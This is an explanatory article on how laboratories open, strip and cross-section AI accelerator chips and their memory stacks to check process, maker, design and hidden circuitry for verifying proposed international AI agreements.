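# Destructive Physical Analysis of Chips for Treaty Verification

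## What a destroyed chip can tell a treaty inspector

Destructive physical analysis is the examination of a manufactured part by taking it apart. Analysts open a computer chip's protective housing, strip the silicon inside layer by layer, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which resolves features far too small for visible light. This destroys the chip. Manufacturers use the method to find out why a part failed, and companies use it on rivals' products when they suspect that someone has copied a patented design. The photographs show the circuit's layout, and a skilled analyst can usually tell from them which generation of technology produced the chip and which company ran the factory.

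Researchers have drafted proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence, some of which would limit or track the production of AI accelerators, the specialised processors that companies link by the thousand to train and run large AI models. No such agreement is in force. Governments that signed one would want ways to check on each other, which arms-control specialists call verification. They could take a few chips from a factory or data centre, destroy them using the same laboratory methods, and compare the results with what the other side had declared.

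### From silicon to finished accelerator

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc that is 300 mm across in modern plants. The fabrication plant, or fab, builds many copies of one circuit side by side on the wafer. Saws then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies, each carrying a complete circuit. The lithography machines that print the circuit patterns expose the wafer one field at a time. A field usually measures at most 26 by 33 mm, so a single exposure cannot yield a die larger than 858 mm². AI processors have unusually large dies, and several come close to this limit.

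The transistors lie at the bottom, in the surface of the silicon. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on an electrode, the gate, controls whether current flows through a channel. Most leading-edge chips of the past decade use FinFETs, in which the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. The newest use gate-all-around transistors, whose gate wraps around a stack of thin sheets. Fabs sell each generation of technology, or process node, under a name such as "5 nm", but the name no longer matches any dimension on the chip. Pitch, the repeat distance between neighbouring gates or wires, is a better measure. At the 5 nm node, gates repeat about every 50 nm.

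Chip designers usually work with standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation or store one bit, instead of drawing each transistor. Software arranges millions of these cells in long rows, so the same shapes recur all over a die.

A chip's wiring sits above its transistors in metal layers, joined by vertical connections called vias. A leading-edge die has fifteen or more metal layers. The lowest wires connect transistors within a cell and link neighbouring cells. Wires in higher layers are thicker and run further, and the top layers distribute power and connect to the outside of the chip. What the circuit does depends on which transistors are connected to each other. Engineers record this in a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. Recovering a whole netlist from a die requires following the wires and vias through every layer.

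A packaging plant then mounts the die in a package, the housing that protects it and connects it to a circuit board. An accelerator's package holds one or more processor dies beside stacks of memory dies, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An interposer, a thin wiring layer beneath the dies, carries data between processor and memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's advanced processors, also dominates this kind of packaging, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements.

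Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, say a leading-edge chip has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite a figure of up to 100 layers from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. The larger count presumably includes every patterned level, including the vias and the several levels that form the transistors, so it is well above the number of metal layers.

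### Why a fab's records may not be enough

A fab's computer records list the product, process steps and machines for every batch of wafers. An inspector could learn a great deal from these records if they were accurate. The pattern on a wafer comes from a set of photomasks, plates that each carry the image for one layer, and a fab can change products by loading a different set. The same processes are used to make AI processors and phone processors. A state that wanted more accelerators than its quota allowed could therefore record a batch as phone chips, and an inspector on the factory floor would not notice, because wafers travel between machines in closed boxes. Examining one die from the batch under a microscope would expose the false entry, because the two kinds of chip look quite different.

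A chip may also differ from the approved design even if its record lists the right product. Baker and colleagues consider a state whose staff load a compromised design into the chipmaking machines, and a designer who publishes false performance figures. They add that such a scheme needs a fair number of accomplices, any of whom might reveal it, so laboratory analysis need not be the only defence.

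### Fab monitoring in the published proposals

Most proposals start from the fact that very few plants can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* would track every chip it covers from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility, and would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for hidden data centres, and they list monitoring fabs as one way to locate chips at the outset. The 2025 version of their report describes a registry where owners would record their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and would have to update the record at every sale.

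*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections to confirm that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips, or makes only authorised designs. It also lists a check that new chips carry any governance mechanism the agreement requires, meaning circuitry that restricts or reports what the owner does with the chip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors examine a sample of chips for the same purpose, possibly part-way through production. Neither paper specifies how inspectors would examine the chips, which matters because the circuitry has features some tens of nanometres wide and may lie under fifteen layers of metal.

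A few sources explicitly mention laboratory work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions independent teardown analysis, in passing, as a way to infer a chip's performance under an agreement that restricts research on better AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a four-level scheme by Miles Brundage and colleagues for auditing AI developers. The top level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, but Brundage and colleagues say the highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

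Baker and colleagues come closest to a laboratory specification, although they give it only a table entry and some notes in an appendix. They would take a random sample of chips, remove the layers one at a time, and scan each layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). Analysts would check that the manufactured layout precisely matches the claimed layout (the drawing of every shape on every layer), and that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist, with no analogue additions. These are extra parts that work through electrical effects outside the digital logic. Baker and colleagues mark all of this as technically ambitious. They, too, are concerned more with security than with production limits, and want a state to be able to trust chips that report on their own use.

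Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive technique that can image a leading-edge chip, and they say it is unclear whether one can be imaged and stripped layer by layer. They think finished chips beyond a certain complexity cannot be verified unless the parties build them together. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the laboratory work because the semiconductor industry has established methods for failure analysis and intellectual property disputes. Harack and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. No known method proves that two chips are identical, so a state could take dozens apart and still not know what the others contain.

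The weight of this second objection depends on the violation, as Harack and colleagues grant in a note. If cheating means altering hardware on a large scale, random inspection constrains it. If a single doctored chip inside a secured cluster can leak sensitive data, no sample gives enough assurance. Cheating on a production quota looks much more like the first case. A state gains little from a handful of extra accelerators, and if it makes many, it runs a real risk that a random sample will include some. The size of that risk depends on the number of samples, which in turn depends on cost and laboratory capacity. This holds only if the extra chips pass through places where inspectors take samples.

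### Questions an inspector may ask of a sample

Inspectors can most easily learn what kind of chip it is. Even a low-magnification image of the whole die shows the floor plan. On a typical AI processor, many identical blocks dense with arithmetic circuits fill much of the area, and the connections to the HBM run along the edges, whereas a phone processor has many different kinds of blocks. If an agreement defines AI chips by performance, such as operations per second or memory bandwidth, the image gives only part of the answer. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the layout to establish how many operations the chip can perform, or how much data it can move, in each clock cycle. Analysts can't read the clock speed off the layout. They have to measure it on a running chip, for instance from its electromagnetic emissions, so they need an intact specimen as well as a destroyed one.

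An inspector may also need to know which process and which manufacturer made the die. An agreement could confine production to named fabs or forbid processes beyond a certain node, and a die made with a forbidden process would be a violation even if its circuit were harmless. The evidence is in the die's dimensions and materials, such as the gate pitch, the shape of the fins and the metals in the lowest wires. Companies use different dimensions and materials for what they sell as the same node, so a small piece of a die can be enough to identify its maker.

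To check that a chip is the declared product, the analyst must compare it with layout files deposited by the designer or with a reference chip that both sides accept. Comparing floor plans would catch a crude substitution, but confirming an exact match means going through every layer. Manufacturers also often sell one die design as several products, disabling blocks or slowing connections in the cheaper versions by blowing tiny fuses on the die or through firmware, the software built into the chip. Because such products hardly differ in structure, a treaty limit that fell between two of them would be difficult to verify with a microscope.

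Undeclared circuitry is the hardest of the four. A hidden function may take up only a few cells among millions, so ruling it out requires searching the whole die, or a part that both sides agree is critical. Even a perfect match with the declared design can't rule it out, because the designer may have put the hidden function into the design before declaring it. Baker and colleagues therefore want checks on the design as well as on the silicon. Missing circuitry can also be hard to detect. They warn that a security block meant to attest to the chip's software might be present on the die but be a decoy, which an analyst would discover only by tracing its connections to the rest of the chip. They also want analysts to scan the read-only memory that holds the first instructions a chip runs at start-up, since malicious firmware there could evade software checks.

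The last two questions can require examining far more of the die than the first two, so an inspectorate would benefit from choosing its question before ordering any analysis.

### Bare silicon and finished accelerators

Where inspectors take a sample affects both the analysis and what they can learn from it. At a fab they can ask for whole wafers, single dies after sawing, or wafers partway through production. Elsewhere they will mostly find finished accelerators.

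| Sample | Preparation before delayering | What the sample cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafer | Cut out one or more dies | Amount of memory, number of dies per package |
| Bare die | Clear any solder bumps and protective film from the surface | The same, and its position on the wafer unless someone recorded it |
| Half-finished wafer | Cut out a die; fewer layers to remove | Any wiring that the fab has yet to add |
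| Finished accelerator | Detach it from its board and cooler, open the package (decapsulation), separate the processor dies from the memory and interposer | Which plant ran the process, if a company runs it at several |

Inspectors who take samples from a fab don't have to open a package without damaging the dies. They also know where the samples came from, as long as they pick the wafer themselves and keep it in their possession. A finished wafer contains dozens of copies of the same die, so if one is ruined during preparation, they can use another.

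Wasil and colleagues consider a half-finished wafer. Once the transistors are in place, an analyst can measure the process and recognise the floor plan, with less metal to strip than on a finished chip. But the netlist is incomplete until the last wire is laid, and a fab could alter the upper layers after the inspector has left. Such a sample is therefore useful for the first two questions but cannot settle the other two.

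A finished accelerator takes more work to analyze but reveals more about the product. It includes the HBM, and a large amount of HBM is one of the clearest signs of a current AI chip. Accelerators are also the only samples that a government without access to the fab can get, by buying them or seizing them in transit.

### The number of chips made

Whatever the sample, the analysis identifies it and does not count its siblings. A die from the ten-thousandth wafer looks like a die from the first. Laboratory work does help with one part of the sum, because the output of a fab is roughly

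chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield,

where the yield is the share of dies that work. Measuring a die gives the middle term. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, a common approximation is π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*), in which the second part allows for the incomplete dies round the edge. A 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die give about 65. A thousand unreported wafers could thus hold at most some 65,000 such processors, fewer after testing. The number of wafers and the yield have to come from somewhere else.

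Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors could count the chips a fab makes, using methods that mostly have precedents in nuclear arms control. To catch a fab that declares its machines but under-reports its output, he would install instruments on the production line or its power supply, track the fab's purchases of materials, and monitor everything that leaves through the gates. To catch undeclared machines inside a declared fab, he would also search the building and check its layout for secret rooms. Separately, inspectors would take random samples soon after production to detect tampered chips. Wasil and colleagues propose a cruder bound on output, based on the plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines.

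None of these counts would cover a fab that inspectors do not know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, covert production of frontier chips is infeasible today because the plants are so large and complex. If that changes, a destroyed chip might give the first warning. An accelerator bought on the open market whose dimensions and materials match no declared process would point to an unreported manufacturer, though it would not show how many chips that manufacturer had made.

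## Opening an accelerator package and freeing its dies

An accelerator bought on the open market arrives at the laboratory as a sealed module, often still attached to a circuit board and a cooler. Its processor dies lie face down inside, glued to the parts beneath them and usually surrounded by hard black plastic and a metal lid or frame. The laboratory can learn a fair amount from the outside of the module before cutting into it.

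### Inspecting the closed package

Analysts first photograph both sides of the module, because later milling may destroy the markings on the package. These markings normally give the manufacturer, part number, date code and production lot. They prove little by themselves, since anyone with a laser engraver can relabel a chip, but they record what the seller claimed the part to be.

Silicon barely absorbs X-rays but copper and solder do, so an X-ray image shows a package's wiring and solder joints while the dies themselves are almost invisible. Analysts can usually still count dies lying side by side, because the joints form a dense grid under each one. A view from the side, or a three-dimensional image computed from many angles, can also reveal stacked dies. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* (Torrance and James, 2009) describes how analysts at Chipworks, the Canadian company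 where Torrance and James worked, took apart an Apple iPod nano and inspected its 64-gigabit memories with X-rays and an optical microscope. Each memory consisted of two stacked packages with four 8-gigabit dies in each.

X-rays cannot show the transistors in an intact package. Asadi's university lecture slides, *IC Reverse Engineering*, compare two images of a payment card's chip. The three-dimensional X-ray image has a resolution of 0.7 µm, about fourteen times the distance between neighbouring gates at the 5 nm node, whereas the SEM image has a resolution of 10 nm. Finer X-ray methods exist, but Asadi says they need samples no more than a few tens of micrometres across, so an accelerator would still have to be cut.

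Laboratories can also inspect a package with scanning acoustic microscopy, in which a probe sends ultrasound through water into the package and records the echoes. Air reflects nearly all of the ultrasound, so cracks and places where the glue has come away stand out. *Advanced packaging for tomorrow's electronics*, from the electron microscope maker Thermo Fisher, lists the technique alongside X-ray tomography as a way of finding faults in packages with several dies. A treaty laboratory could instead use it to choose the least damaged of its samples to open first, and to record any damage that was there before its own staff touched the part.

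### Acid on an ordinary plastic package

Most chips are encased in moulded plastic, an epoxy resin filled with fine mineral particles. The usual way to remove it has changed little in decades. A technician cuts a shallow pit over the die with a mill or a laser, then dissolves the resin beneath with hot nitric acid, sulphuric acid or a mixture of both. The technician rinses away the debris and repeats the acid and rinse until the die is clean. If a laser has removed all but the last few micrometres of plastic, the acid may take only seconds.

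*Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) explains that the die survives because the fab seals its front with a protective layer, often silicon dioxide, and its back is plain silicon thick enough to withstand careful treatment. Ceramic packages need other methods. According to Torrance and James, analysts use heat or mechanical force to remove the lid or detach the die from its base, or they polish the ceramic away.

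Acid is harder to control on newer packages. Klengel, in work published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, finds that it can't open a small area very selectively and that it fails increasingly often as resins become more resistant. Acid also attacks exposed metal, so exposure time matters especially for stacked dies, where the upper dies sit in the acid until it reaches the lower ones. *Innovative Decapsulation Methodology for Multi-Stacked Die Devices* (2026) describes a process for three-level stacks that begins with a laser and finishes with a controlled acid etch. The process cut acid exposure by 98.9% and ended the damage to the bond pads, the metal squares where wires attach to the die.

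### From the lid down to the dies

An accelerator has far more exposed metal that could be lost. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes how TSMC builds one using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), its family of packages for large processors. Processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, connected to it by microbumps, tiny metal joints that repeat every 30 to 60 µm. Hardened epoxy, called underfill, fills the gap under the dies, and moulding resin fills the space around them. Larger solder bumps, 150 to 200 µm apart according to *HexaMesh* (2022), connect the interposer to the package substrate, which resembles a small circuit board.

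TSMC sells this assembly with either a lid, which covers the dies and spreads their heat, or a ring, which only stiffens the edge of the package. With a ring, removing the cooler exposes the backs of the dies.

If the package has a lid, laboratories can mill it away, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. A cutter removes the metal in thin passes and must stop before it reaches the silicon. Between the lid and the dies is the thermal interface material, a soft layer that carries heat from the dies to the lid. This layer is a film in the TSMC package and a gel in older designs. Technicians scrape off or dissolve any that remains after milling. Instead of milling, they can cut the adhesive around the rim and lift the lid off whole, which is quicker but pulls on the dies wherever the thermal material sticks to them.

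The next step is to remove the moulding resin. Acid would clear it, but often also corrodes the microbumps, bond pads and substrate, according to Biswas, Varshney and colleagues in *Physical Security Assessment of Advanced Packaging Structures*. Hunt, Bader and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages*, met the same problem at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries while looking for a broken connection in an interposer. A conventional oxygen plasma, a reactive gas that burns off organic material, would have taken too long. Adding a fluorine compound cut the time to a few hours, but the mixture ate through the interposer's protective layer and damaged the wiring they wanted to inspect.

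The successful method used a laser, then a narrow jet of microwave-generated oxygen plasma. The laser thinned the resin to 200 µm. The jet then removed the rest along one edge of the interposer in twelve cycles, each of which included an ultrasonic bath to wash away the mineral particles that oxygen does not burn. This took about eleven hours and left the interposer's surface intact.

Biswas and colleagues used the same kind of plasma on an accelerator, Nvidia's Tesla P100 from 2016. They removed the resin between the processor and its memory, down to the interposer, and saw no damage. They couldn't clear the underfill beneath the dies because too little gas penetrated the narrow gap. An analyst would have to cut with a focused ion beam (FIB) to reach the microbumps, which destroys the material it cuts through.

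They also say that this plasma leaves a device in working order, which would let inspectors measure its clock speed after opening the package. But they leave keeping a commercial package of this kind running after opening to future work, so for now an inspectorate should set aside an unopened specimen for the measurement.

### Separating a die from its interposer

With the resin gone, the analyst sees the blank backs of the dies, because the transistors and wiring face the interposer. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the analyst can look through it to the circuitry. Asadi's slides include an infrared image of a quad-core AMD processor, thinned from the back to 2 µm, in which the layout of the cores is clearly visible. An inspector who only wants the floor plan may therefore not have to remove the die.

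This shortcut will probably fail on some future accelerators, because the newest processes put the power wiring on the back of the die, where it blocks the view. *ISTFA 2025 System in Package (SIP) User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026), a magazine report on a meeting of failure analysts, lists limited access due to backside power delivery among the field's new difficulties.

If the die has to come off, analysts can heat the package to melt the solder, but the underfill still holds the die, so they have to weaken it with heat or chemicals before they can lift the die without breaking it. They can instead turn the package over and grind away the substrate and then the interposer until only the die and its bumps remain. This destroys the interposer, which matters little if they are studying the processor. Grinding by hand can crush a thin die, so some laboratories remove the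 last of the material chemically. *Microwave Induced Plasma Etching for Selective Organic and Silicon Deprocessing* (2026) describes a plasma that removes bulk silicon and stops at copper pads and silicon dioxide.

The appropriate approach depends on what the package's dies sit on. TSMC's product description, *CoWoS*, distinguishes three variants. The materials and dates in this table come from TSMC, and the last column follows from the materials.

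| Variant | What the dies sit on | In volume production since | Consequence for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One slab of silicon, up to about 2,700 mm² | 2012 | Oxygen plasma leaves it whole; analysts must grind or etch it, and it cracks easily |
| CoWoS-R | Polymer layers with copper wiring | 2023 | Chemicals that remove the underfill also attack the interposer |
| CoWoS-L | Resin with small silicon bridges set into it | 2024 | Resin and silicon wear away at different rates, so an even surface is hard to keep |

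If inspectors want a record of the interposer, CoWoS-R's is the easiest to photograph because an optical microscope can resolve its finest wires, which are 2 µm wide. It is also the easiest to ruin because those wires lie in polymer that the plasma burns. A silicon interposer resists chemicals better, and analysts can strip it one layer at a time, much as they would a die.

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell accelerator, uses the CoWoS-L variant, according to *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* by TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for paying customers. The silicon bridges in such a package carry signals between neighbouring dies and hold capacitors that steady the power supply. Hu and colleagues describe a TSMC test package with three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges, which is more than 21 pieces of silicon even if each memory stack counts as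 one. An agreement that regulates the number of dies in a package would have to specify which of these count, or an inspector with an X-ray image could easily report the wrong total.

Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC measures them in reticles (full lithography fields), counting each as about 830 mm². It recommends CoWoS-R or CoWoS-L for interposers larger than 3.3 reticles. TSMC (2026) is producing 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. Larger packages are harder to keep flat and to fit into instruments, but if the ten processor dies shared a design, each package would supply more copies of it.

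Some dies cannot be separated because hybrid bonding has fused their copper pads directly, leaving no solder to melt or underfill to dissolve. AMD's MI300 accelerators use hybrid bonding. TechInsights' *Fabs Unpacked* mentions a consumer example, Apple's M5 Pro, in which the dies are bonded face to face. An analyst has to grind away one die to see the other, and needs a second package to examine the die that was ground away.

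### Taking a memory stack apart

The analyst removes HBM stacks from the interposer the same way as processor dies and, for most purposes, can leave each stack in one piece. The bottom die, called the base die, is a logic chip that handles communication with the processor, and the memory dies sit above it. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias run vertically through the dies, and in current products tiny bumps connect each die to the next.

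The clearest published example is the Micron HBM3E that TechInsights extracted from a B300. The stack holds twelve 24-gigabit memory dies, or 36 gigabytes in total, on one base die. Samsung's HBM3E from AMD's MI350X accelerator also has twelve memory dies and one base die, according to TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Samsung fit them in by making each memory die thinner than in its previous generation, HBM3.

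To identify a memory stack, analysts cut through it vertically, polish the cut face and examine it with an SEM. One image is enough to count the dies. The manufacturer is harder to determine, but there are only three large ones, and they build their stacks differently. TechInsights measures the spacing of the bumps, the density of the vertical vias and the chemistry of the underfill. SK hynix has generally filled the gaps between dies with a liquid resin, whereas Samsung and Micron have used a film. The memory dies also carry markings, and their floor plans differ from one generation to the next. TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* covers a stack from an Intel server processor and gives the part number, memory generation, manufacturer and process.

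An inspector can tell roughly how fast the memory can be from its HBM generation, which matters if an agreement limits memory bandwidth. According to TSMC's product history, a 7 nm GPU from 2019 reached one terabyte per second with four HBM2 stacks, or about 250 gigabytes per second each. A single HBM3E stack can exceed one terabyte per second. An accelerator may run its memory below the rated speed, so the rating is an upper limit.

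Only an analyst who needs the circuit of a particular memory die has to take the stack apart. A combination of laser, mechanical and chemical techniques can expose a large, thin die in a stacked package, but the package warps and dies crack as the analyst works down to each one (Kor, Liu and colleagues, *Decapsulation of 3D multi-die stacked package*, 2015). Kor, Liu and colleagues were looking for a way to reach all four dies in a stack and keep each one intact. Those dies were 100 µm thick (Kor, Liu and Gan, *Sample Preparation for Deprocessing of 3D Multi-Die Stacked Package*, 2020). An HBM3E stack is about 720 µm tall, which leaves an average of about 55 µm for each of its thirteen dies, including the bonding layer beneath it.

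### Broken samples and spares

Silicon, copper and resin shrink by different amounts as a package cools after assembly, and because they are bonded together, this leaves stress in the package. Each time an analyst removes a layer, the rest can warp a little. A large die only a fraction of a millimetre thick may then crack, sometimes hours later.

Susan Li of the chip designer Marvell told failure analysts at a 2025 meeting that polishing adds stress of its own, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Sample Prep User Group* (2026). One remedy discussed there was to let layers separate slightly on purpose so that the area of interest can relax. Analysts must also distinguish cracks that were already in the chip from cracks they made, and *Backside Analysis–Driven Root Cause Confirmation of Sample FA Cases* (2026) recommends examining the back of the die to do this. The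 distinction could matter in a treaty dispute if one side accused the laboratory of destroying evidence.

How much damage matters depends on the question the analysis has to answer. A cracked die still shows its floor plan, and a fragment is enough to identify the process. Corroded bumps don't matter if the analyst will grind them off anyway. Full extraction tolerates much less damage, since a crack or a patch of corroded wiring interrupts thousands of connections. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* warns that a single scratch from a dust particle can ruin a sample.

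No laboratory seems to publish how often it ruins an accelerator, so an inspectorate has to estimate how many packages to collect. If it only wants the floor plan, the memory type and a cross-section, three packages look reasonable: one to open, one to cut and one in reserve. Measuring the clock speed requires a fourth package that still works.

Full extraction needs more samples. Karadağ and colleagues say that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, and that analysts often sacrifice the first by cutting across all its layers. At Chipworks, Torrance and James wanted a separate die for each metal layer and another for the transistor gates, so a processor with fifteen metal layers would need sixteen dies. Nvidia's B100 contains two large processor dies, according to Electronic Design's *Seeing the Unseen in 3D-Stacked Semiconductors*. If the two are alike, eight packages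 would be enough, provided nothing went wrong.

Early attempts would probably run into problems because there is little published work to learn from. Karadağ and colleagues cite only one paper on milling the lid off a package with several dies, and none of the papers they surveyed discusses opening a ceramic package. Their survey covers only work that is mainly about recovering circuits, so it leaves out some relevant research. For example, Biswas and colleagues opened the P100 to look for security weaknesses. The bibliography of *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) also includes a journal article on reverse engineering a system-in-package (several dies in one housing).

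Much of the practical knowledge is in industry. ASM International's *Sample Preparation and Device De-processing* (2026), a conference programme, lists a talk by engineers at the chipmaker Analog Devices on milling down to selected dies in a multi-chip module. TechInsights evidently has working methods for current accelerators. A treaty laboratory would probably have to hire people with this experience or use up many packages while its own staff gained it.

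### Die photographs and markings

Once the package is open, an inspector knows how many dies it contains, how large they are and how they are arranged. In a B100, for example, the HBM stacks lie along the top and bottom edges of each processor die. Die size is the remaining value needed to estimate how many dies fit on a wafer. An optical microscope measures it to within a small fraction of a millimetre, although saw cuts vary slightly from die to die.

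On a modern processor, the top metal layers carry power across the whole surface and hide most of the circuit blocks in a photograph of the die's front. Analysts therefore image the floor plan through the back in infrared, or remove the wiring first. The front often does show writing, since designers commonly draw a company logo, project code, year or revision number into the metal near an edge, where it has no electrical function. Torrance and James identified the image sensor in a Sony camcorder as an IMX013 after removing the die from its module.

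Such markings are harder to fake than the text on the package, because changing them requires a new photomask, but the designer can leave them out or copy someone else's. They are most convincing when they match the rest of the die. Comparing the floor plan with a photograph of a known chip is a much stronger test, because disguising the layout would require redoing a large part of the chip. This comparison can also link two products with different names, much as TechInsights linked Huawei's Ascend accelerators to dies made by TSMC.

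A die's floor plan and markings do not reliably show which fab made it. A designer can order similar chips from two fabs, and the differences between their processes are far too small to see at this magnification.

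## Cross-sections that identify the manufacturing process

Analysts can tell one foundry's process from another's by cutting a die open and looking at it from the side. (A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs.) The cut exposes the layers in the order the fab laid them down, from the silicon to the top metal, and an electron microscope can measure each one. Torrance and James took most of their process information from cross-sections because views from above gave them little.

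Laboratories also use the first, sacrificed die to plan how to strip the others. A technician needs a method that removes one layer and stops at the next, so the choice depends on the materials and thicknesses of both. Torrance and James advised starting with a cross-section of any unknown or unusual chip, and said that a modern laboratory would have more than a hundred recipes to choose from. In one 65 nm phone chip from Texas Instruments, they found four conducting materials and six insulating ones. The metal layers were between 0.15 and 1.4 µm thick, and some insulating films were only 47 nm thick, so etching one for slightly too long would cut into the wires below.

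Wire spacing varies even more from top to bottom in newer chips. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes the first public teardown by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also sells teardowns to clients. The firm cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor, and found fourteen metal layers. Wires repeat every 32.5 nm in the lowest layer and every 4.6 µm in the highest, about 140 times as far apart.

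An SEM image of a polished cut is enough to measure the upper layers. Transistor features can be only a few nanometres wide, so analysts usually measure them with a transmission electron microscope (TEM).

### Cutting out a slice

A TEM forms an image from electrons that pass through the sample. Few get through unless the sample is very thin, so analysts cut out a lamella, a slice some tens of nanometres thick. They do this with a focused ion beam, usually of gallium, in an instrument that also has an SEM, through which the operator watches the cutting.

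The analyst first chooses where to cut, normally using the floor plan as a map, because logic, memory and input-output circuits contain different transistors. A fin-cut runs across the fins and shows them end-on, while a gate-cut, at right angles to it, shows the gates end-on. Wires in successive layers also run at right angles to each other, so a fin-cut shows the even-numbered metal layers end-on and a gate-cut shows the odd-numbered ones. A laboratory needs both cuts to measure every layer. The angle has to be accurate because a slice 5 µm long that is one degree out drifts sideways by 87 nm, which is more than the distance from one gate to the next on the Kirin 9030.

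The analyst then covers the chosen spot so that the ion beam does not erode it. *Forming and Compliance-free Operation of Low-energy, Fast-switching HfOxSy/HfS2 Memristors* (2024), a study of experimental memory devices, describes a common method of depositing about 100 nm of platinum with the electron beam, which does little harm, and then several micrometres more with the ion beam. A cheaper coating can also work. *Optimization-Based Thickness Estimation and Depth-Resolved FIB-Induced Damage Characterization via Multislice Electron Ptychography* (2026) describes protecting silicon with ink from a yellow permanent marker.

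Next the operator mills a trench on each side of the covered strip, leaving a wall between them, and cuts underneath the wall to free it. In the lift-out described in *Operando Electron Microscopy of Nanoscale Electronic Devices on Non-Conductive Substrates* (2025), a fine motorised needle picks up the wall, and platinum welds hold it to its new support. The wall is still far too thick at this stage; in the memory study it measured about 2 µm.

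The operator therefore thins the slice from both sides, with the beam at 1 to 3 degrees to each face, according to *Atomic-scale effects behind structural instabilities in Si lamellae during ion beam thinning* (2012). The researchers who used the marker pen thinned their silicon to 200 nm and then 100 nm at 30 kV. They thinned the best-finished part further, to 60 nm at 5 kV and then to about 30 nm at 2 kV. The lower voltages limit the damage from gallium ions, which knock silicon atoms out of position and leave a disordered layer on each face. This layer makes up a larger share of a thinner slice.

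A processor is harder to thin than plain silicon. The ion beam removes copper, tungsten and glass at different rates, which leaves vertical streaks, called curtaining, on the face of the slice. Operators reduce the streaks by tilting the slice a few degrees either way as they polish. If the slice bends or breaks, the analyst has to cut another beside the first trench. A die has room for many attempts, unless the feature of interest occurs only once.

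### Why the slice has to be so thin

A TEM image flattens the full thickness of the slice, so features at different depths overlap. On the Kirin 9030, the fins are roughly 5 nm wide and repeat about every 32 nm. A gate-cut 100 nm thick therefore contains three fins, one behind another, with gate metal and insulator between them, and the image is a grey mixture with no sharp edges. A 30 nm slice may contain a single fin, but most of its thickness is still the material on either side of the fin.

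Fin-cuts are less affected by this because each fin runs straight through the slice. The fin's outline stays sharp as long as the slice lies within one gate. A slice thicker than the gate's length also includes part of the neighbouring source or drain, where current enters and leaves the transistor. These regions have a different shape, so their outline overlaps the fin's.

Heavier elements scatter electrons more strongly, so when the detector collects electrons scattered at wide angles, tungsten contacts and the hafnium in the gate insulator look bright and silicon looks dark. At the highest magnifications, the columns of silicon atoms are visible. Their spacing is known very precisely, so the analyst can check the microscope's scale against it.

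Brightness alone rarely identifies a material, so analysts also use energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS). The electron beam knocks inner electrons out of atoms in the slice, and as each atom recovers it can emit an X-ray whose energy is characteristic of its element. A detector counts these X-rays at every point of a scan, and software turns the counts into a map of each element. Torrance and James used EDS more than any other chemical method, but warned that in films little more than a nanometre thick the analyst is close to counting atoms.

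EDS corrected a mistake in the Kirin 9030 teardown. The analysts were looking for more types of logic in the graphics processor, and one cut showed three fins of one kind and five of the other in each row, which looked like a very unusual logic design. The element maps showed that the cut had landed on the neighbouring memory. Ahmad and Wagner describe this as lucky, since it gave them the dimensions of a memory cell. An inspector with one image and no element map might have reported a process that does not exist.

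### Reading the pitches

A foundry fixes the main dimensions of a process and gives them to its customers as design rules, so chips with quite different circuits have the same pitches if the foundry made them on the same process. Pitch is also easier to measure accurately than the width of a single line. An image 560 nm wide contains about ten gates on a 7 nm-class chip, so an analyst can measure across the whole row and divide by the number of pitches, which spreads the error over all of them.

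The same teardown included a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on its N6 process. The figures below are from Ahmad and Wagner.

| Measurement | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | TSMC N6 (Helio G99) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Standard-cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest metal layer (M0) | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
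| Pitch of the next layer (M1) | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Contact to the gate | Above the working part of the transistor | To one side |
| Calculated density, million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 107.7 |

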